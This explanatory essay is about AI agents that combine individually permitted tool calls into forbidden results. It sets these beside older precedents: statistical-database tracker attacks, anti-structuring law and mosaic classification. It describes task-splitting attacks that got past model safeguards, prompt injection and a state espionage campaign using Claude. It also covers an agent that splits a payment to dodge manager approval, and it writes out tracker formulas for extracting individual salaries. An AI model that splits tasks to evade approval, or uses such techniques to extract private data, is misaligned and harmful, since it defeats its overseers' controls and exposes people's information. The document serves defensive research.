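# Inference control, anti-structuring law and classification by compilation as precedents for AI agents that combine permitted actions

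## How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. The people who deploy an agent limit it with permissions, which software usually checks one step at a time. An agent can pass every check and still produce a result its deployers have forbidden, because the rule it breaks applies to the steps taken together.

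Researchers gave this failure at least three names in the autumn of 2026. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls it a compositional authorization failure, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cumulative authorization failure, and *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a compositional policy violation. The problem is much older than AI agents. Financial regulators, designers of statistical databases and officials who classify government secrets all had to deal with people who reach a forbidden result by allowed steps, and they left a long record of methods and failures.

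### Agents, tools and permissions

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives a model its tools. The scaffolding shows the model a list of tools, and the model writes a structured call to one of them. The scaffolding executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A pure chatbot has no such loop. *Agent Security RFI*, a comment from the think tank CNAS, describes it as taking a message and returning a response.

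A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts reads as well as writes, so looking up a calendar and making a bank transfer are both tool calls. NIST limited its notice to agents that can make persistent changes outside the agent system (changes to "external state"). That limit is too narrow here, because an agent that only reads can also reach a forbidden result.

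A permission is a rule about which calls an agent may make and with which arguments. It is often a credential with a scope, such as "files.read", which lets the holder read files. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope does not encode the purpose of the task, the recipients the user had in mind or when the task ends. An agent that works with an employee's credential has the employee's access, but Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) observe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that the credential does not supply the judgment with which the employee normally uses it.

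In security engineering, a principal is the person, organisation or agent that an action and its authority belong to. When a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a bill, the principals are the bookkeeper, the company that set the agent up, the agent itself and any helper agent it uses. Anyone who wants to add up actions needs to know which principal each action counts against. For example, two payments that one agent makes for two different managers may or may not belong in the same sum.

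The usual safeguard is the per-action check, which allows or refuses each step without regard to earlier steps. It stops many violations, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Hossain and colleagues call such a breach a local violation, because the proposed call and its arguments are enough to show it. A cumulative violation can be detected only by relating the call to earlier events. In their example, an agent has the job of reconciling invoices from a company's suppliers, and its user wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name is unremarkable, but the step is forbidden because the agent earlier copied raw rows into the file.

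### A formal statement

The whole ordered record of an agent's actions and their results in a task is its trajectory. Pandey and colleagues write the actions as *t* = *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ. They assume a local check, *auth*, that answers yes or no from the current state and the proposed action, and a global policy, Φ, that expresses what the user authorised for the task as a whole. A failure is then a trajectory for which

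*auth*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ) = yes for every *i* from 1 to *n*, and yet *t* ⊭ Φ,

where *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the state just before action *a*ᵢ and ⊭ means "does not satisfy". In words: every action is a permitted action, and the sequence produces a forbidden outcome.

What a check can catch depends largely on the state it receives along with the proposed action. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the $100 limit, and exceeds the daily limit by $20. A check that receives only the current purchase has no basis for refusing the third, however accurate it is, because the third looks the same as the first. A check that also received the running total would catch the breach, but it would then be a trajectory monitor, a control that judges an agent's next action in light of the steps already taken,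 rather than a per-action check.

Looking for a single step to blame does not help either. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer's policy requires escalation of any application with three or more material exceptions. An application starts with four. One component removes an exception by merging two records, and another removes one by classifying a discrepancy as immaterial. Two remain, so the application goes through without escalation. Either change alone would have left three exceptions and still required escalation, so whichever component ran second brought the application below the threshold.

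Some prohibitions concern how an agent's runs differ from one another. Pandey and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Two weeks might have the same free slots, but a busy block is a confidential interview in one and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers Tuesday in one case and Thursday in the other, and only the reason for the busy block explains the difference, its offers depend on something it had no authority to disclose. Each message on its own is a harmless proposal of a free slot. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. The rule compares runs with each other, and a single run always agrees with itself, so every run complies when examined alone and any alarm would be false.

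### One office agent and its three tasks

Suppose that a company with 40 staff gives one agent access to its payroll database, its accounts and its calendars.

In the payroll task, the agent may ask for the average salary of any group of 5 to 35 people, but it must not reveal what any one person earns. It asks for the average over the ten people in the design team and gets $62,000. Then it asks for the average over the same team without its head, Ana, and gets $60,000. Both groups are within the size limits. The team's salaries total $620,000 with Ana and $540,000 without her, so she earns $80,000.

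In the invoice task, the agent may pay invoices under $5,000 without approval, and a manager must approve the rest. The agent makes four payments of $4,500 to one vendor, $18,000 in all, and no manager reviews them. If the company wants a person to approve large spending with a single vendor, the rule has failed. It is harder to tell whether someone has evaded the rule, because a cleaning firm that bills $4,500 every quarter produces the same four payments as one $18,000 bill split into four.

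In the calendar task, the agent is allowed to read travel calendars, room bookings and legal invoices because it plans trips, books rooms and files bills. The calendars show the chief executive and the head of finance in the same small city three times in one month. A room booking carries the name of a company from that city, and a law firm has billed for work on a merger filing. Each record is routine, but the agent can infer from them, without any arithmetic, an acquisition that the company has not announced.

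In the payroll and calendar tasks, the agent or its user learns something forbidden. The invoice task instead produces a forbidden effect, as would a sequence of steps that widened someone's access rights. An effect leaves a record, so an accountant can list the four payments and sometimes recover the money. A user who has learned a salary can't be made to forget it, and may have done the subtraction on paper, where no software logs it.

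Definitions in the literature tend to fit forbidden system effects better than forbidden disclosures to a user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a prohibited outcome as a system effect that the security policy rules out, such as sending data outside or gaining unauthorised privileges. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a forbidden effect has taken place, and they exclude unsafe text. By that standard, an agent telling its user Ana's salary would not count as a successful attack.

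For forbidden knowledge the fitting definition comes from Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, under the name of aggregation inference. Take authorised accesses to resources *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ and a synthesis function *f* that combines them into a result, *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ) → *r*. The question is whether the principal who asked may have *r*. In the calendar task the resources are the calendars, the bookings and the invoices, and *r* is the news of the acquisition. Tallam gives reasons why agents make an old problem harder. The function *f* is now a neural network whose behaviour no one has formally specified. The agent may find new resources as it goes along, so no one can list them beforehand, and the person who receives *r* may not know what went into it. (*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on AI interfaces to databases, uses the same term more narrowly,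 for inference from averages and other aggregates, as in the payroll task.)

Someone other than the agent's user can learn the secret. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) deals with research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. An outsider who observes the search queries over time can combine them to reconstruct what the documents contain, even though each query looks innocuous.

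### Who or what splits the task

The four payments in the invoice task could come about in four quite different ways.

A user may split a task on purpose. For example, a manager who wants to avoid questions about an $18,000 bill might tell the agent to pay it in parts. Programmers can split coding tasks in the same way, and *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents with harmless-looking work tickets that add up to an exploitable program. The agent may never see the whole task, particularly if each ticket starts a new session with no memory of the last.

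An attacker may plant the instructions, as in Hossain and colleagues' story of the auditor. This is called prompt injection. The developer's instructions and untrusted content enter the model as one stretch of text, and the model treats part of the content as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system later processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely, because language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. In the office example, the vendor's invoice would contain a hidden instruction to pay in instalments of $4,500.

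The agent may also work around a limit to finish its task. For example, if a bill is due and the manager who could approve it is on leave, the agent may split it into four smaller payments without being asked to. NIST's notice separates attacks from this kind of risk, in which an uncompromised model games its specification or pursues a misaligned objective. An engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes overeager behaviour from a misaligned model with its own goal, and both from honest mistakes and prompt injection.

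The forbidden result can also come about by accident. The vendor sends four genuine invoices, the agent pays each when it arrives, and the total passes a level at which the company would have wanted to be consulted. Kurady and colleagues concentrate on such cases, in which no component has a bug and nobody means harm. Tallam also holds that aggregation inference arises from normal operation and requires no adversary.

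A security engineer can treat the four origins as interchangeable. Millstone and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted whether the cause is an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task, and they design their controls so that nobody has to identify the cause. A judge's or manager's decision, however, depends almost entirely on the origin. The list of payments is the same in all four cases, so evidence of purpose has to come from the manager's message, the text of the invoice, or the agent's record of how it planned the work.

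### Three precedents

The payroll task falls under inference control, which covers any method that stops users from deducing protected facts from permitted answers. The two averages that exposed Ana work like a tracker, a set of permitted queries whose answers can be added and subtracted to get the answer to a refused query.

The invoice task resembles structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement. US financial institutions must report a customer's cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day, and federal law forbids splitting a larger sum to avoid the report.

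The precedent for the calendar task is classification by compilation, in which a government classifies a collection of individually unclassified items because together they reveal something that needs protection. Under the related mosaic theory, officials should withhold harmless pieces of information because an adversary could combine them into something harmful.

Several papers on agents draw these comparisons. Tallam traces aggregation inference to statistical databases and the handling of classified information. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that conventional database access control may miss cumulative leakage when an agent writes the queries. Kurady and colleagues name the rules on transaction structuring as the regulatory precedent for their purchasing agent. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a scenario in which an agent splits a large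 remittance to stay below reporting thresholds.

The mosaic is the most popular comparison. *MosaicLeaks* builds on it, and so does *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which describes how an agent could identify an anonymous social media user. The user posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and says it is for a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus and shows the name of a city. The agent could then fill in the missing details from the conference's public list of accepted papers, which includes authors and affiliations.

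Most of these comparisons take only a sentence or two and note a resemblance. Surapani and colleagues go further and ask how many of the older defences would still work. They write that the analogy with databases holds "at the principle level", because individually authorised accesses can combine to produce unauthorised knowledge. But the mechanisms differ. Research on database inference assumes fixed data and statistical queries, whereas an agent's tools return changing material of many kinds, which the model combines by reasoning in ordinary language. Query auditing, which records answered queries and refuses a new one that would complete a disclosure, therefore does not carry over directly, nor does adding random noise to answers.

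This judgement comes from a literature review, not an experiment, and it fits one of the office agent's tasks better than the other. The payroll task meets the old assumptions almost perfectly, since it involves a single table of 40 rows and only averages. A query auditor could refuse the request that leaves Ana out, whether or not a language model wrote it. The calendar task has no equation to solve, and before the deal exists, nobody can list which trips, bookings and bills would reveal it.

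## Tests in which AI agents combined permitted actions

### Agents that work out a secret

An agent can discover secrets such as the office's unannounced acquisition while doing exactly what its user asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to write the week's expense report. The assistant reads a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. It finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". Although nobody has attacked the assistant or asked it to speculate, it adds to the report that the employee may be looking for a job with the competitor. The report then goes to the employee's manager.

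Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks on this pattern. In each task, two to five tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. The agent needs those results for its task, so it can't avoid the sensitive conclusion by reading less. The agent first sees the request and descriptions of six tools, and picks the tools it wants. It then receives stored results from those tools and writes an answer. An answer counts as a leak if it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion. Language models judged the answers, and people who checked a 30% sample agreed with about 90% of the verdicts.

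The latest results, from 2026, cover six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Spreading a secret over more sources did not protect it, as the models leaked 78.7% of the conclusions that took two results to infer and 93.4% of those that took five.

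Some leaks are small additions to a correct answer. In one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same two results and had to say whether an anonymised record matched an identity check. GPT-5.4 only confirmed the match. Qwen3-32B also explained, though the task did not require it, that a code in the record indicated a "justice status", with custody and a court outcome.

Telling the models to be discreet did little to reduce leaks. Qiao and colleagues tried three instructions on four of the models, such as to include only what the task requires. With the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, the best instruction lowered leaks from 89.4% to 86.7%. With reasoning on, leaks fell from 81.4% to 69.8% at best, while task completion dropped from 97.9% to 94.2%. Extra training on good and bad answers worked somewhat better for Qwen3-32B. On a separate set of 500 tasks, it cut leaks from 78.4%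 to 64.8% and lowered task completion by 1.4 points.

In this benchmark the agent does the combining and there is no adversary, which makes it the closest of the tests to ordinary office use. But 88.6% is not an estimate of how often ordinary use goes wrong, because the designers put a secret in every task. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading the results as a rate for deployed systems. Estimating that rate would require sampling real requests to assistants and counting how many could expose a secret of this kind.

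A user can also direct an agent to find the secret. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. A model with web search then looked for publications that matched the projects the scientists described. Li confirmed the match for six of the 24. Some of the matching publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

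Finding a paper from a description is an ordinary library task, and Li reports that splitting the work into such tasks was enough to get past the models' safeguards. The user split the task, and the agent combined the evidence by comparing the methods, timelines and teams in an interview with what it found online. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

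Six interviews are few, and Li had no list of true names to check them against. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) repeated the exercise on all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages, so that the correct identities were known. They tested whether fifteen configurations of models from 2025 and 2026 could name the speaker, and allowed most configurations up to ten web searches.

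The five best, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight Kimi K3, correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Of the names that the six strongest configurations marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. The share of speakers named correctly is far above 3.4%, probably because everyone behind the synthetic interviews has a public page that describes them. Wen and Li say that this share does not apply to the population at large.

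Even without web access, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. A trajectory monitor could therefore list every page an agent has opened and still miss one of the facts the agent combined.

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. Masking names of people, places and organisations, the standard way to anonymise text, lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because the details that identified people were mostly ordinary phrases about a role or a project. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, but also made the interviews factually wrong.

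An instruction not to identify anyone worked best, with an average of 21.6%, but that figure counts only the names in final answers. In 37% of the cases where the agent withheld the name, it had already retrieved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, yet its searches found the right person for 62% of the interviews. Similarly, when Qiao and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found that in 11% of their runs the secret appeared there but not in the answer. Anyone who checked only the answers would have passed these runs as safe, although the secret was already in a log that other people or programs might read.

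### Outsiders who put the pieces together

*MosaicLeaks* measures the risk that an outsider could learn a secret by combining an agent's web searches, even if the agent's final answer does not reveal it. Most of its 1,001 research tasks need both private documents and the web. Each task is a chain of questions, and the agent needs the answer to one question to understand the next. In one chain, the agent must find how much online traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document. The next question is about something else that was also 15%, which the agent must look up on the web. An observer who sees two searches about Lee's Market's traffic, and then a search that contains "15%", can guess the figure.

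The observer in the tests is another language model, which receives only the web queries, in order. A run counts as a leak if the observer recovers at least part of a private fact.

Six open-weight models leaked in 9.7% to 42.9% of runs. The one that leaked least, Gemma4-31B-IT, also solved the most chains (63.6%), so an agent does not have to leak to be useful. An instruction to avoid making revealing queries affected the models very differently. It cut Gemma's leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9% and lowered its task success by about three points, but StepFun-3.5-Flash leaked in about 40% of runs with or without it.

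Training that rewarded only success increased leaks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, went from solving 48.7% of the chains to 59.3%, but its leaks rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It learned to make more web queries, 7.4 per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more information. When the training also penalised queries that revealed information, alone or combined with earlier ones, leaks fell to 6.5% and the model still solved 58.1% of the chains. It still searched the web more often than the untrained model, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% before training.

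A much simpler measure was a filter that kept track of the names and figures the agent had met in private documents and deleted them from its later web queries. On the untrained model, this reduced leaks from 34.0% to 11.6% without any loss of task success. A stricter filter, which deleted every name and figure it recognised whether or not the agent had seen it in private documents, reduced leaks to 3.8% but lowered task success by six points. The first filter avoided this loss because it used the agent's history to decide what to delete.

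All these rates depend on how capable the observer is. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over as observer and judge on 100 of the chains, it found leaks in 52.0% of the untrained model's runs, compared with the original observer's 38.3%. Privacy training reduced Opus's figure to 14.3%, but Opus could still tell what the agent was researching in 75.7% of the runs, and the topic may be all that a company planning an acquisition needs to keep secret.

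*MosaicLeaks* assumes an observer, such as the operator of a search service, who sees every query for one task with no other traffic mixed in. It also excludes web questions that an agent could search for without using the previous answer. Both choices raise the leak rates, so the paper is better evidence about which defences help than about how much companies leak today.

An outsider can learn more by questioning agents than by only listening to them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) divides a company's data among several agents, each with its own table. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another might match customer numbers to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. An attacking agent questions them one after another and combines their answers, while each defending agent sees only the questions it receives. In one scenario,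 the attacker infers from John's purchases of a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test that he is secretly monitoring his heart, though he has no diagnosed heart condition.

Patil and colleagues used 119 scenarios, which included harmless tasks that also required joining answers from several agents, so they could measure how much a defence interferes with harmless work. Qwen3-32B played the attacker, and three models from 2025 played the defenders. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, then the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

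| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Sharing question histories and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

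With Qwen3-32B as the plain defender, 68.9% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as for harmless tasks. The two rates were also equal with Gemini-2.5-pro. These defenders apparently did not distinguish attacks from ordinary work, and the attacks that failed probably did so because of ordinary mistakes.

Giving an agent its history helps only if the model can use it (second row). A list of dangerous combinations and a record of past questions made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B and little to Gemini-2.5-pro, but GPT-5 stopped 92.1% of attacks when it had both. The weaker models needed to be told to work out what the questioner already knew and might want, and this made them too cautious. Gemini-2.5-pro, for example, then completed only 52.9% of the harmless tasks.

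In the vote shown in the last row, the defenders pooled their histories and refused a question if any one of them objected. With the weaker models, the defenders stopped between 86% and 90% of attacks and completed slightly more harmless work than the plain defenders. But each scenario had only one questioner, so every question in the pool came from the same principal. An attacker who approached each agent under a different name would be harder to catch, and the experiment did not test this.

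Patil and colleagues also gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, to measure how much the defenders would reveal to a competent attacker. They did not measure how often an attacker would find the right questions unaided.

### Sequences with forbidden effects

The tests described so far concern knowledge, but *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests actions. It measured whether a malicious user could get agents to do something harmful, such as cause a financial loss, through a series of tool calls that each look harmless, which it calls tool chaining. A group of language models plays the user, which splits the task into steps and keeps track of the goal while the agent carries out the steps. For comparison, the user also tried to persuade the agent to do the harmful task as a whole. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last two columns show tool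 chaining against two common defences, a safety reminder in the agent's instructions and a classifier called Llama Guard that screens the user's messages.

| Agent's model | Persuasion | Tool chaining | Chaining with reminder | Chaining with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
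| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 46.7 |

Claude-4.5-Sonnet resisted persuasion far better than the other models, but chaining still succeeded against it in 73.3% of cases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its safeguards work against open requests but fail when a request is split into parts. That is plausible, but the comparison is slightly uneven because they allowed up to 20 turns for chaining and only seven for persuasion.

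Jiang and colleagues checked that their tasks were harmful by confirming that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. As an agent, the same model then completed 94.6% of the chained tasks. It could evidently recognise the harm when given a whole task, so it completed the chained tasks because it did not see them whole.

Llama Guard blocked about half of the successful attacks on some models and far fewer on others. The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the classifier would also have blocked. The attackers rewrote their messages when an attempt stalled, and every test ran in a simulated environment. The attack success rates therefore describe what a determined user can achieve with models from 2025 or earlier, not how often an agent combines such steps on its own.

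Two other tests had similar results. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious users succeeded in an average of 91.2% of attempts across 483 cases and eight agents. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 14 routine-sounding office requests (71%) led an agent to plan steps that each passed the checks but together broke company policy, although 14 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

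Attackers have also used this approach outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate and passed them to separate instances of Claude, which did not see the larger purpose. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

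Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's software combined Claude's actions by keeping track of the operation and collecting the results across many sessions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak the operation made several requests per second, more than any human team could have typed. A slower campaign would not have stood out like this, and one detected case doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models. If the group had spread the same tasks over several companies' models, each company would have seen only some of them.

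## Limits on single queries in statistical databases, and the tracker attack

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) defines a statistical database as one that lets its users retrieve only aggregate figures, such as counts and averages, about groups of the people or firms it describes. A census database provides only such figures, but a hospital's database may also let doctors read patients' full records while limiting researchers to statistics computed from them.

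Aggregate statistics can reveal information about individuals when the groups are small. In 1963 the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 doctors in Illinois. The bureau had divided the doctors into more than two dozen categories and then by specialty and area, so readers could identify individual doctors. Online databases made the problem harder because users could define their own groups and get an answer at once. In the 1970s computer scientists looked for a rule that software could apply to each query as it came in.

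### Refusing groups that are too small or too large

A user of such a database describes a group with a formula that joins attributes by AND, OR and NOT. The matching records are the query set. Adam and Wortmann show how a small query set can reveal one person's data. Suppose a user knows that Mr X is a 42-year-old man who works for the ABC company. The user asks a hospital database how many patients fit that description, and the answer is 1. The user then adds "and has schizophrenia" to the formula. If the answer is still 1, Mr X has the diagnosis, and if it is 0, he doesn't.

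Designers therefore made their systems refuse small query sets. They had to refuse very large ones too, because a user could ask about everyone except Mr X and subtract the answer from the total. Denning (1982), in *Cryptography and Data Security*, gives the resulting rule. In a database of *N* records with a limit *n*, the system answers a query about a set *C* only if

*n* ≤ |*C*| ≤ *N* − *n*,

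where |*C*| is the number of records in *C*. The total for the whole database can be an exception. Refusing it would achieve nothing, since a user can add the answer for any permitted group to the answer for everyone outside that group.

The office agent's payroll rule has this form, with *N* = 40 and *n* = 5.

### The individual tracker

Jan Schlörer, who studied medical data banks in Germany, showed in 1975 that users could get around such limits if the query language offered AND together with either NOT or OR. The subtraction that exposed Ana's salary is an attack of this kind, and it works just as well on someone the user can only describe. Suppose the company has ten engineers, nine of them men, and a user wants to know what the one woman earns. The system refuses a query about female engineers because only one record matches, but it gives the average salary of all engineers, $100,000,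 and of the male engineers, $98,000. The ten salaries therefore total $1,000,000 and the men's total $882,000, so the woman earns $118,000.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, describe the general method. The user splits the description of the target, *C*, into two parts, so that *C* = *A* AND *B*. Here *A* is "engineer" and *B* is "woman". The tracker is *T* = *A* AND NOT *B*, the male engineers. If *q* stands for a count or a sum over a group, then

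*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

The method works whenever *A* and *T* are both of a permitted size. The user can also use it to answer yes-or-no questions. To learn whether the woman has had a disciplinary warning, the user counts the engineers who are male, have had a warning, or both, and subtracts the number of male engineers. The difference is 1 if she has had a warning and 0 if she hasn't.

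Belonging to a small team does not protect a person's salary. Suppose the legal team has only three members, two men and a woman, so the system refuses any query about it. The user can instead ask for the total salary of legal and the eight people in accounts, then for the total of accounts and the two men in legal. These query sets have eleven and ten members, so the system answers both. The accounts salaries cancel in the subtraction, as do the men's, which leaves the woman's salary. Schlörer called padding such as the accounts team a mask.

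To use an individual tracker, an attacker must already know a description that fits only the target, and must build a new tracker for each person.

### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues removed both drawbacks. Their general tracker is any formula *T* whose query set satisfies

2*n* ≤ |*T*| ≤ *N* − 2*n*.

In the payroll, that means any group of 10 to 30 people. Such a group can exist only if *n* is at most *N*/4.

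The user first finds the total for the whole database, in case the system doesn't publish it:

*q*(All) = *q*(*T*) + *q*(NOT *T*).

If *C* is too small for the system to answer, the user then computes

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* OR *T*) + *q*(*C* OR NOT *T*) − *q*(All).

The formula holds because everyone is either in *T* or outside it. The two queries on the right therefore count each person outside *C* once and each person in *C* twice. Subtracting the total leaves only the people in *C*, each counted once.

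Both queries are also always permitted. Since *C* has fewer than *n* members, *C* OR *T* has at least 2*n* members and fewer than (*N* − 2*n*) + *n* = *N* − *n*. The same is true of *C* OR NOT *T*, because the group outside *T* also has between 2*n* and *N* − 2*n* members.

Suppose the company hired 22 of its 40 staff before 2022, and the user uses this group as *T*. The user multiplies each average by the number of people to get the totals below.

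| Query | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hired before 2022 | 22 | $1,700,000 |
| Hired in 2022 or later | 18 | $1,300,000 |
| Hired before 2022, or a female engineer | 22 | $1,700,000 |
| Hired in 2022 or later, or a female engineer | 19 | $1,418,000 |

The first two rows give a payroll of $3,000,000. The last two add up to $3,118,000, so the female engineer again earns $118,000. The user did not need to know when the company hired her, because if it had hired her after 2022, her salary would have been added in the third row instead of the fourth, with the same result.

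If *C* is too large instead of too small, the user applies the method to the people outside *C* and subtracts the result from the total:

*q*(*C*) = 2*q*(All) − *q*(NOT *C* OR *T*) − *q*(NOT *C* OR NOT *T*).

According to Denning, a user can get any refused statistic with at most five queries, even if the user doesn't know whether the set is too small or too large and tries the wrong formula first. Once the user has the total, each further small group takes two queries, and the same *T* works for all of them.

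The method needs no prior knowledge of the data because *T* depends only on the size of a group, which the user can find by asking for counts. The user can learn that one female engineer earns $118,000 without knowing anybody at the company, but has to know who she is to connect that salary to a name.

### How common trackers are, and what they cost to find

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever *N* is at least 4*n* and the records fall into at least 2*n* + 1 distinguishable classes. For the payroll that means 11 classes, so 11 different job titles would be enough. Denning reports that Schlörer later found another sufficient condition: the largest group of indistinguishable records has at most *N* − 4*n* members. The payroll meets this condition unless more than 20 of the 40 staff have identical entries for team, sex, year of hiring and every other field a query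 can use.

Real records vary a great deal. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart. Researchers want this variety because they can learn little from a database of nearly identical people, but the variety also makes trackers available.

Finding a tracker takes little effort. Schlörer calculated that if all values of an attribute are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Real values are less evenly spread, and in 1979 Denning and colleagues knew of no definitive study of real databases. Denning and Schlörer then designed a search that starts with one group that is too small and another that is too large, then adds to the first and removes from the second until one of them is the right size. The number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm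 of the number of possible combinations of attribute values. When they tried the search on a medical database, it often found a tracker in one or two queries. They tested only one database, but nothing about it suggests that finding a tracker there was unusually easy.

### Tighter limits on each query

Raising *n* above *N*/4 rules out general trackers. But at *N*/4 the system already refuses half of all possible group sizes, which Denning considers too many for most statistical work. Denning and colleagues also found an attack that works for *n* up to *N*/3, using a pair of trackers and at most seven queries.

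Schlörer's union tracker can work even when the minimum query-set size is almost *N*/2. Suppose the payroll system answered only queries about groups of 19 to 21 people. A user could divide the 40 staff into two groups of 20 and choose the one that does not include the target. The user could then ask for that group's total salary with and without the target, and subtract to find the target's salary. Denning concludes that controls on query-set size alone are "doomed to failure".

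Other controls restrict the wording of a query instead of the size of the group. One rejects any query that mentions too many attributes. In a sample of 100 records from Schlörer's medical data, no patient could be singled out with fewer than four attributes. A limit of three might therefore have prevented most disclosures there, but it would also have blocked many harmless queries.

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) discusses a more selective version, which refuses queries based on how finely their attributes divide the database. If the company has six teams, a breakdown by team and sex has 12 cells, averaging 3.3 people each. A system that required an average of at least five would refuse every query that combined team and sex, including the one about male engineers. That would stop the first attack on the female engineer's salary, but it would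 also stop an honest analyst from comparing men's and women's pay within teams. It would not guarantee safety either, because a breakdown with a high average can still contain a cell with one person.

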